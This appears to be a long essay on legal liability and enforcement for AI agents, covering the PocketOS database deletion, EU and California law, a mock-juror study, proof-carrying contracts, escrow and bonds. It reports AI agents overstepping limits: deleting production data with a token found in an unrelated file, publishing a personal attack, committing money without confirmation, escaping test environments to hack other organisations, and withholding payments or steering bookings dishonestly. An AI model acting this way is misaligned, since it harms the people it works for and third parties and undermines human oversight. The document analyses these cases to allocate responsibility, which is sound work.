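On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups with a single command, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The failure involved at least four companies. PocketOS, which makes booking-management software for car-rental businesses, was using Anysphere's coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its database was hosted by Railway, a cloud-hosting company.

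*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the incident. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send the delete command to Railway. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

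In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab agrees with Crane on the sequence of events but disputes his claim that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway offered narrower tokens and that this one had the widest access available, though he conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He also acknowledged that deletions through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through the channel the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since changed this. It also recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

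Any of several changes would probably have prevented the damage. The model could have asked before deleting anything, Cursor could have blocked the command, PocketOS could have kept the token off the machine, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. If each of these four failures was necessary for the damage, all four companies have a degree of responsibility of 1, and the Shapley value assigns each a quarter of the loss. But if we counted Railway's broad token and its immediate deletion as two failures, there would be five in total, and Railway's share would rise to two fifths even though the facts were the same.

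Under the Downstream Principle, PocketOS was responsible for choosing to use the chain of services. But Railway was downstream of the agent's command, and Burgess holds that a tool is responsible for the access it allows. So Railway would be responsible for carrying out the deletion, whoever sent the command.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left Anthropic's share of the blame for later discussion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers and PocketOS as the deployer. It includes Railway's systems among the technology involved, but doesn't list Railway as a developer or deployer.

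Contracts might allocate the losses quite differently. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in September 2026, a customer who lets Cursor run code without confirmation assumes all the risks, including data loss. The terms also cap Anysphere's total liability to a customer at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A company with a separately negotiated agreement would have different terms, and the standard terms in force in April may also have differed. Under terms like these, PocketOS could owe its own customers for the disruption but recover very little from Anysphere, even if we assigned Anysphere a large share of the responsibility.

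The agent's widely quoted "confession" doesn't help much to divide responsibility. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken its rules. A model writes such an explanation after the event, based on the conversation so far, and may just be agreeing with an angry user. The command in Railway's records is much better evidence of what happened.

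### Logging handoffs and identifying agents

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another. The entry would record which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also wants every agent to have a verifiable identity that connects it to its developer, since even a perfect log is of little use if nobody knows whose agents it lists. Some of the technology exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, has published conventions for recording what agents do. NIST, the US standards agency, has made agent identity a research priority.

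In the sensor order, a signed log at the distributor could already prove what F's agent reported, and a record of the next handoff would show that the distributor's agent forwarded the figure unchanged. In the PocketOS case, a log of handoffs would have added little, because everyone knew within hours which agent had sent which command. The companies disagreed about who should have prevented the deletion. Identifying the sender as an AI agent might have been more useful. Railway's system treated the command like any other authenticated request, but if the request had identified its sender as an AI agent, the system could have asked a person to confirm the deletion.

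Logging may be a bigger problem commercially than technically. The audit tool adds a delay of only about 8 milliseconds, but a complete record of the sensor order would show the retailer that the distributor pays €18 for the sensors and buys them from E and F. The retailer might then buy from E and F directly. Instructions to an agent can also contain a company's maximum price, its sales plans or its customers' names and addresses. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require companies to keep no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. This is hard to reconcile with storing every message in case of a lawsuit.

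Companies could reduce this problem by keeping their own logs and exchanging only a digital fingerprint of each entry. If a dispute arose, F would disclose the entry to a court or arbitrator, who could check it against the fingerprint. The companies would need to mix random data into each fingerprint, because otherwise a competitor could discover a price by trying plausible numbers until one matched. Both sides of a handoff should also keep a record, so that one company can't hide a message by leaving it out of its log.

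Revealing which company is behind an agent carries commercial risks. If F's agent can tell it is dealing with a large distributor that urgently needs stock, it may quote a higher price, and a marketplace could use identities to shut out a rival's agents. A trusted registry could give each agent a pseudonym and reveal the company behind it only when someone brings a credible claim. But the registry would hold a valuable list of who trades with whom, and someone would have to decide which claims are credible.

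Hu and colleagues consider the objection that such records favour large companies, which can more easily afford them. They reply that a lack of trust limits the use of AI agents more than the cost of keeping records does. Even if that is true of the industry as a whole, a small supplier still has to pay for the logging on every order. Regulators could require full records only for transactions above a certain value, or only for actions that are hard to reverse. A threshold based on price alone would miss some serious cases, such as the command that deleted PocketOS's database, which cost nothing to send.

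## Which liability rules would make someone pay?

The retailer can claim its €1,800 from the distributor because the distributor promised to deliver 1,000 sensors. If the distributor went bankrupt, the retailer would have to turn to supplier F, with which it has no contract, and would probably recover nothing. The retailer ended up with less money than it expected, but F's false report injured nobody and damaged none of the retailer's property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. Most legal systems let a company recover such a loss from someone who broke a contract with it, but seldom from a
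 stranger who was merely careless.

The usual justification is that financial losses spread. F's report could also have cost the retailer's customers money, and their customers in turn, and F had no way to estimate the total. Companies can still be liable if they lie, or if they carelessly misinform someone they know will rely on them, which was roughly the basis of Moffatt's claim against Air Canada. But if a sensor caught fire and burned down a customer's house, the customer could sue the manufacturer even without a contract between them. The table compares the main kinds of claim.

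| Basis of the claim | Who pays | For what | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party to the contract | The lost bargain | A promise and its breach |
| Negligence | Anyone whose carelessness caused the harm | Mostly injury and property damage | Carelessness, causation and foreseeability |
| Employer's liability, by analogy | The deployer | The same losses as negligence | That the agent acted carelessly while doing its job |
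| EU product liability | The maker of the agent or of a defective component | An individual's injuries and damage to private property or data | A defect, the damage and the link between them |

### Judging an AI agent's care

An AI agent can't be a defendant, so a court hearing a negligence claim has to examine the people and companies around it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, say a company could be negligent under American law by choosing an agent without checking it properly or by failing to supervise it. They think that if the agent picks a bad helper, this is more likely to count as poor supervision.

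*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case from February 2026 in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator had reportedly let the agent write blog posts and did not review this one. The maintainer would not need a contract to sue, because the law protects reputation, and a court could find it careless to let an agent publish without review. But if the operator had read the agent's first fifty posts and found nothing wrong, it might have been reasonable to stop checking, and the maintainer could then lose a negligence claim however bad the post was.

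Foreseeability is also hard to establish, because a developer can't predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user can't predict every step an agent will take. Some scholars reply that it's enough to foresee that agents will sometimes go wrong in this general way. Yao accepts that this may show a company had a duty to take care, but objects that it doesn't help a court divide fault between a developer and a user.

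Yao therefore proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. The agent should check its plans against its limits, be open about what it doesn't know, confirm important steps with the user and keep a log. Yao's example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. An agent that had to confirm such a commitment would have woken him up or waited. A court can check fairly easily whether an agent had these features, but an agent with all of them could still cause harm.

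### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer took every precaution. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a deployer could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested its agent well. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that companies should answer for AI as they do for human staff, because otherwise they would have a reason to replace careful people with careless software. It cites a German court that held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

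An employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, so under this analogy a court would have to ask whether a person who acted as the agent did would have been careless. This test works well enough when an agent deletes a database without asking, but less well when it does a task that no person could do, such as comparing 10,000 offers in a minute.

An employer also usually isn't liable for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", meaning a substantial departure from the job for personal reasons. A small "detour" doesn't relieve the employer of liability. Yao would apply this distinction to agents that drift away from their tasks without checking with the user. However, an injured person can still sue an employee who was on a frolic, whereas an AI agent has no money to pay damages. If the deployer isn't liable, the victim has to claim against the developer, so Yao combines this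 rule with strict product liability.

Companies are generally not liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, and courts decide who counts as one partly by how much control the company had. A shop that rents an agent from a software firm could argue that it had hired a contractor. This argument would be stronger the less the shop controlled the agent, so the rule could discourage shops from supervising the agents they rent.

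### What the EU's new product rules cover

Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU has long applied it to defective products, and its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends it to software. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, so the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date.

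The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that an AI system is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and that its developer is a manufacturer. A company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm built it. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

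Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they used it only for work, and for the loss of data not used for work. If an AI agent wiped a family's photos, the family could claim the cost of restoring them. The directive would not cover an incident like the PocketOS deletion, both because PocketOS is a company and because the data was for business. If a freelance photographer used her laptop and picture files for both work and private purposes, the directive would cover damage to the laptop but not the loss of the files.

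The directive excludes pure economic loss. Under it, the man in the Davos case would not recover the nearly €4,000 he eventually paid to attend, and a person whose agent invested their savings badly would not recover the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client, and the directive would not change that.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. This could be hard if the relevant logs belong to the company, so the directive includes several rules on evidence:

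- Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must require the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

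The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence. A developer might well use this defence when a model does something that no test had revealed. But the company can't use its contract terms to limit what it owes an injured person, so a $100 cap like the one in Anysphere's terms would not help.

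The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member argued that if a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative". That is a fair reply to people who think liability rules hold back innovation, but product law already covers exploding chargers. Product law does not cover claims by businesses, or by people who have lost only money, and the withdrawn proposal would have helped them only where national law already allowed their claims.

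### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

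AB 316 bars a company from arguing in its defence that its agent acted by itself. It doesn't create a new claim, so the victim still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. For software that is unpredictable by nature, arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did is not very different from the defence that AB 316 removes.

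AB 316 also doesn't specify which company must pay, an omission Srinivasan criticises. If agents from three companies cause harm together, each company can still blame the other two.

### When agents choose other agents

Under US product liability law, a company that assembles a product from other companies' parts is responsible for the whole product. The maker of a part is usually liable only if the part itself was defective or if the maker took a substantial role in fitting it into the product. For instance, a firm that makes sound brake pads is not liable just because a carmaker puts them on a car that is too heavy for them.

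Srinivasan objects that this rule assumes somebody chose the parts in advance. Suppose a family's household agent finds a heating agent in a public directory and connects it to the boiler. The heating agent turns off a safety switch and starts a fire. The household agent's developer had never heard of the heating agent, so it is odd to call the developer the assembler, but no one else fits that description any better.

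The EU directive makes a manufacturer liable for a defective component if it connected the component to its product, or authorised or consented to the connection. According to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not forbidding the connection. The developer could therefore argue that it only made the connection possible. The family could reply that the developer's own software made the connection, and the text doesn't settle who is right.

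This gives developers a reason not to vet outside agents, because a developer that approves them one by one could be liable for all of them, while one that lets its agent connect to anything might not be. A court could avoid this by finding an agent defective if it connects to anything, since the directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. The developer would then owe the family full compensation, because a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. The family could also sue the maker of the heating agent, if it could find out who that was.

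Srinivasan suggests that legislators could presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The family would then have one obvious company to sue, which would have a reason to keep the logs it needed to defend itself. But this could be harsh on a small developer whose agent handed the work to a large company's agent.

### When one of the parties can't pay

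Suppose an AI agent causes a €100,000 loss, and a court finds the deployer 20% at fault and the agent's user, who is insolvent, 80% at fault. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim gets €20,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole €100,000 from the deployer, whose €80,000 claim against the user is worthless.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several compromises that American states have adopted. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault. Others divide the share that the victim can't collect among everyone else at fault, which can include the victim. The table shows what the victim would receive in the example, and in a second version where the victim is 10% at fault, the deployer 20% and the insolvent user 70%.

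| Rule | Blameless victim | Victim 10% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Joint and several liability | €100,000 | €90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only at 51% fault or more | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Uncollectible share divided by fault | €100,000 | €66,667 |

In a few states, a victim who is even 1% at fault gets nothing under any of these rules.

The EU directive requires member states to allow joint and several liability when more than one business is liable for the same damage. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions instead divides liability in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

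### How mock jurors moved the blame

In American trials, a jury often sets these percentages. The jurors have to divide the fault among people and companies, even if they mostly blame the AI. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on where this blame goes. They recruited 199 US residents online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each person two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss.

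In one case, a restaurant owner who shared a server with an electronics shop asked an AI agent to fix his slow website, and the agent deleted the shop's order records to free up space. In the others, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, an AI system leaked an unpublished novel, and a man with a kidney condition fell ill after combining an AI diet plan with a friend's advice to fast.

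Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and repeated the task with an on-screen calculator that showed what each defendant could owe.

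About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one of their cases. Participants blamed it in 40% of answers about the leaked novel and 37% about the deleted records, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet, where the researchers had written the deployer's part as harmless. People who thought of AI systems as having minds were at most slightly more likely to blame them.

Three participants gave the same answer for the leaked novel at first, with 10% of the fault for the victim, 40% for the deployer, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15% quite differently:

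| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Participant 99 | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Participant 33 | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Participant 167 gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. Participant 99 roughly kept the other parties' shares in proportion, and participant 33 moved blame away from the deployer. With participant 33's percentages, the victim's maximum compensation would be $15,000 lower than with participant 167's. If the user couldn't pay, proportionate liability would give the victim $30,000 instead of $55,000.

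Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73% moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. This figure includes people like participant 99, so it is worrying only if we think the deployer should answer for everything the AI does. After the researchers allowed for proportional changes, blame still shifted towards the victim or the user in 27% of answers. Some of that shift could come from people changing their minds, which the study couldn't check because it had no comparison group that simply answered twice.

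The researchers also tested whether jurors would adjust how much fault they assigned to get the victim paid. A third of the participants learned rules under which payments change gradually with fault, and the rest learned a rule with a sharp threshold. Under joint and several liability, for example, a deployer with 1% of the fault can owe all the damages, and under another threshold rule a victim with 50% of the fault gets nothing.

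Jurors rarely reacted to these thresholds. Only 3.9% of answers crossed one, compared with 2.3% in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

The participants who crossed a threshold and explained why gave reasons unrelated to the payment rule. One assumed that the deployer had promised to keep the novel safe, which was not in the case description, and raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which the deployer could owe everything. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

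Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could apply joint and several liability to companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to reach a rich defendant. The evidence supports this only tentatively. The estimated effect of joint and several liability was 0.6 points, with a confidence interval of −6.4 to 7.5. Real jurors also deliberate together and hear from lawyers who know where the thresholds are. The proposal would not help in the 24% of AI-blaming answers where only the victim's share grew.

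American employment law suggests another solution. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, which put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If courts did the same for AI agents, the deployer would take on whatever share of fault the jury assigned to the agent.

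### Victims with no contract

In mid-2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and broke into other organisations' systems, as Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*. The victims had no contract to rely on. The developers were running the models themselves, so no outside customer could share the blame.

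Negligence is the most natural claim, because it depends on what the developers did. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that a misconfiguration had connected its models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. A court could find the misconfiguration careless without judging the models' behaviour. Any developer would also struggle to call such an incident unforeseeable now that several have happened.

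The kind of loss the victim suffered may be a bigger obstacle. If a company spent €200,000 checking its systems and found no damage, a court might treat the whole sum as pure economic loss. The federal anti-hacking statute at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity* lets some victims recover such costs, but it generally requires intentional access, and the testers did not intend their models to enter anyone else's system.

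The EU's product rules would not help these victims either, because the victims are organisations rather than individuals and use their data for work. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service, which could well apply to an unreleased model. AB 316 would prevent a developer from arguing that the model had acted by itself, but the victim would still need grounds for a claim. Common-law courts impose strict liability for a few very dangerous activities, such as blasting, but this rule mainly covers physical harm. A court would have to extend it considerably to cover a hacked company's losses.

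### The party best able to prevent the loss

Gabison and Xian discuss an economic argument for placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For a defect inside an agent, that is usually the provider, because users can't inspect the agent properly or fix it. Providers object that they can't predict how customers will use their agents and don't want to accept a risk they can't measure. Once the law is clear about who is liable by default, a provider and its customer can decide in their contract who bears the loss, but the hacked companies never had a chance to negotiate.

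Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply a similar principle to agents that work inside a user's account on a platform, as Perplexity's did on Amazon. They propose that an independent certifier approve agents that meet safety standards, and that platforms then have to let those agents in. They divide responsibility as follows:

| Party | What it would answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the user's authority, unsafe automation, privacy breaches, missing logs and misleading claims of compliance |
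| Platform | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, and careless login or interface security |
| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions or overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, and failure to update standards after learning of new risks |

Under this table, the provider of the Davos agent would be liable for the sponsorship, because the user had authorised the agent only to find a speaking slot or meetings. But the account holder is liable only for deliberate or knowing misconduct, so the table doesn't cover a user who carelessly gives a vague instruction. It also deals with only one agent in one account, and doesn't set out how two providers should share a loss their agents caused together. Zhang and Xu present the table as a sensible principle and say that their economic model doesn't lead to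 a unique liability rule.

The strongest reason for caution about joint and several liability is the cost to small deployers. A small company with 20% of the fault could have to pay all of a €100,000 loss, which might bankrupt it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this but think better incentives to prevent harm are worth some slower deployment. Their view is plausible for a large AI company, which can change the model, but less convincing for a shop with ten employees that rents an agent and can change little more than its instructions.

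Under the EU directive, a small firm that sells an agent under its own brand must compensate an injured customer in full. It can then try to recover the money from the model's developer, but the developer's terms may cap that claim, because the directive bans such caps only against the injured person. The directive lets a larger manufacturer agree in advance not to recover its losses from a small firm that supplied it with a software component, but this rule doesn't protect a small firm that builds on a large laboratory's model.

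Limiting the customer's claim would help the small firm, but it would shift the loss to someone even less able to prevent it. Legislators could instead keep the claim intact and stop large developers from capping what they owe small firms for defects in their models. The small firm would still have to pay the customer before recovering the money from the developer, so it would need enough cash or insurance to survive until then.

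## What can enforce an obligation before or without a court?

A lawsuit over €1,800 can easily cost more than that, and the retailer can't sue until it has gone without its sensors. Companies therefore have a reason to look for enforcement that works sooner or costs less. They can stop an AI agent from taking a forbidden action, or set aside money that is paid out as soon as a breach is discovered. After a breach, other companies can refuse to deal with the offender, and an insurer or a private arbitrator can do some of the work of a court.

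### Proving that an action is allowed

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, published in October 2026, describes a way to prevent breaches. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which is its only route to the outside world. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action can't break the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

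In the paper's main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three terms must hold at every moment:

- The agent never commits more than €2,000 of the family's money, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel has a rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an "expert", which is an AI model and prompt that both sides fix when they sign.

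The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee in escrow, where neither side can touch it. If the agency's agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Let C(s) mean that a situation s complies with the contract, and let D(s, s′) mean that the action could lead from s to s′ at any point while it runs. The statement is roughly:

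for every s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies C(s), and for every s′ with D(s, s′), C(s′) holds

So the agent has to prove that it has ruled out every bad outcome the tool's description allows, including outcomes that depend on facts it can't see. Such a proof is easy to check, though it may be hard to find.

The agency's agent in the example is dishonest. It tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking complies. The expert then rates it 5 and gives the same rating when asked again. The agent settles for Hotel Aurora, rated 8, at €900. It then receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a fake visa office. The Airlock doesn't recognise the fraud, but it blocks this because the address isn't the consulate's. It also blocks release of the fee while the visa is pending.

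The agent can plan as it likes within the terms. After paying €900 for the first night, it could spend €1,000 on the second and €100 on the third, or the other way round.

The family must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool can do, but it doesn't have to trust the agency or its agent. If a hotel can add a fee that the booking tool's description omits, the agent could overspend even though every proof was correct. The terms also have to express what the family wants. If the contract required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, the agent could book a useless trip and still prove that it met the terms. A hotel could also word its description to get a 7 from the AI expert.

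Blocking forbidden actions can't make an agent finish its work. An agent that does nothing for 30 days breaks none of the three terms. The agency loses its fee, but the family has no trip. If the agent books two non-refundable nights and then stops, the family could end up worse off than if it had never signed. The paper does prove that the Airlock will start either the payment or the refund by the deadline.

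The construction covers one agent under one contract, and the paper leaves groups of agents and subcontracts to a sequel. The distributor could still use it to control its own agent. Suppose its terms capped payments to a supplier at €18 for each unit the carrier has collected. The agent could then have justified paying F €1,800, but not €7,200. F's agent could still have shipped too little. It is unclear how practical this is, because the paper doesn't measure how often agents find the proofs in time or what resources that takes.

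### Escrow and smart contracts

Escrow protects sellers as well as buyers. In the catering experiment by Sajja and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol often withheld the last payment once it had all the food. It could not have done so if the money had been in escrow.

A smart contract, which is a program that usually runs on a blockchain, can hold a payment and release it when agreed evidence arrives. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version for AI agents in which the worker also deposits a stake. The program pays the worker unless the customer objects within a set period and posts a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses their money.

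F's agent sent its report on 1 June, so a one-week objection period would have required the distributor to object by 8 June, possibly before the retailer had counted the sensors. A longer period solves this but makes F wait longer for its money. The matching bond discourages frivolous objections, but it also prevents a customer with little cash from making a justified one.

A smart contract controls only what the parties have put into it, so it can't take money from F's bank account or produce 300 sensors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent in advance, so that the program can reassign the task and the payment if the first agent misses a checkpoint. They would also let the customer charge a defaulting agent for the higher price of a replacement, much like the last step in the sensor order.

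### Do contracts help AI agents cooperate?

A contract that runs itself is useful only if the agents can agree on good terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with a two-player board game.

Both players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player has 14 red chips and the other has 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. Of the 80 boards, both players could finish alone on 20, each needed two chips from the other on another 20, and only the red player could finish alone on the remaining 40.

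In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces those promises. Each of six models played against a copy of itself. On average, they failed to make 32% of the promised payments, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The nonpayment rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. They tried three types:

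- **Run by a program.** A separate model turns the conversation into a list of squares that each player will pay for. Once both players accept the list, a program makes the payments automatically. A player who can't pay scores zero.
- **Read by a judge.** There is no list. Before each move, the separate model rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- **Shared points.** A player promises to give the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal, and a program transfers them at the end.

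Contracts run by a program raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In games where each player needed the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with a program-run contract, but only 46% with an ordinary-language contract read by a judge.

Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so misreadings don't seem to explain this. Both types of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four between them, so they had to make further deals during the game. They accepted half as many deals with a judge-read contract as with a program-run one, and proposed only 1.4 per game, compared with 3.0. They gave the existing contract as a reason for 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% with a program-run contract. The players may have believed that a loosely worded agreement covered more than it did, whereas a list makes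 the gaps easier to see.

When only the red player could finish alone, program-run contracts raised the blue player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to red's. Without contracts, no model got both players to score more than they could have without dealing, and contracts did little to change that. A company in the stronger position would have no financial reason to sign such a contract. Shared-points contracts often favoured one side heavily, and in 39% of them on these boards, only one player stood to receive any points.

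These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may negotiate better, and most played each combination of board and contract only once. The game also makes enforcement unusually easy because the program can move every chip itself, whereas it could not have moved F's sensors.

### How large must a bond be?

A bond is money that a party forfeits if it breaks a promise. It deters cheating only if it is large enough to outweigh the gain, allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

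F has only 100 sensors to send. The distributor pays €1,800 if F's agent reports this honestly and €7,200 if it reports 400, so F gains €5,400 from the false report. Call this gain G, the bond B and the probability of detection p. On average, the false report earns F

G − pB

It stops being profitable when

pB ≥ G, or equivalently B ≥ G / p

If the distributor detects 90% of false reports, the bond must be at least €5,400 / 0.9 = €6,000.

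This assumes that F keeps the payment even after the distributor discovers the shortfall. If the payment stays in escrow until someone counts the sensors, F loses both the €5,400 and the bond when the shortfall is detected. The condition becomes p(B + G) ≥ G, and a bond of €600 is enough. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network that uses this method, where strangers run AI models for pay. The network holds back each worker's recent earnings, so a new worker's bond need only be about a ninth of one payment.

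The table shows how the distributor would fare under different arrangements if it discovers the shortfall and F forfeits any bond to it.

| Arrangement | Distributor's profit or loss on the order |
|---|---|
| Payment on F's report, no bond | −€5,800 |
| Payment on F's report, €6,000 bond | +€200 |
| Escrow until the count, no bond | −€400 |
| Escrow until the count, €600 bond | +€200 |
| Carrier's record checked before payment on 1 June | +€1,400 |
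| F delivers all 400 sensors | +€2,000 |

The early check beats both bonds because the distributor can still buy the missing sensors at €20.

Detection rates of 90% may be optimistic. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing an economy of AI agents, assumes between 33% and 67% for one of its levels of checking. Without escrow, F's bond would have to be about €16,400 at 33% and €8,100 at 67%. The larger bond is more than twice the price of F's whole order, so an honest supplier might well refuse to post it. The law may also limit bonds when poor detection makes large ones necessary. Courts in common-law countries generally refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the interest it protects. F's shortfall leaves the distributor only €7,800 worse off than full delivery would have, so a €16,400 bond could be unenforceable.

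Bonds can also cover harm to outsiders. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a deployer forfeits a bond if someone verifies that its agent caused harm. In return, its liability is capped at the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. The cap would encourage deployers to take part, but it would need legislation because two companies can't limit a stranger's legal claims by agreement. It would also leave victims to bear any loss above the bond.

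### False alarms and new names

A detector can also report a shortfall when an honest supplier has delivered in full. If this happens in 2% of full deliveries, a supplier with a €6,000 bond loses €120 per order on average, a tenth of F's €1,200 profit on a full order. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a supplier can lose its bond even if it is honest. If f is the false-alarm rate, the condition becomes (p − f)B ≥ G, and the required bond rises to about €6,140.

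*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* has a similar limit. With 90% detection and a 1% tolerance for losses to honest workers, a suitable rate of checking exists only if at most 0.9% of checks raise false alarms. AI judges often accept unfinished work, and they would have to improve a good deal to be reliable enough at both detecting bad work and avoiding false alarms.

Someone also has to do the checking. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) proposes paying people out of the offender's stake to find contradictions in signed supply-chain records. If F told the distributor that it had shipped 400 sensors and told the carrier 100, the two signed records would prove that F had contradicted itself. But only the first person to report a contradiction earns the reward, while everyone benefits from the checking, so each watcher has a reason to leave the work to others. An offender could also recover part of its own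 stake by having a friend report it. The scheme would also miss a consistent lie, because if F falsely told everyone 400, its records would not contradict each other.

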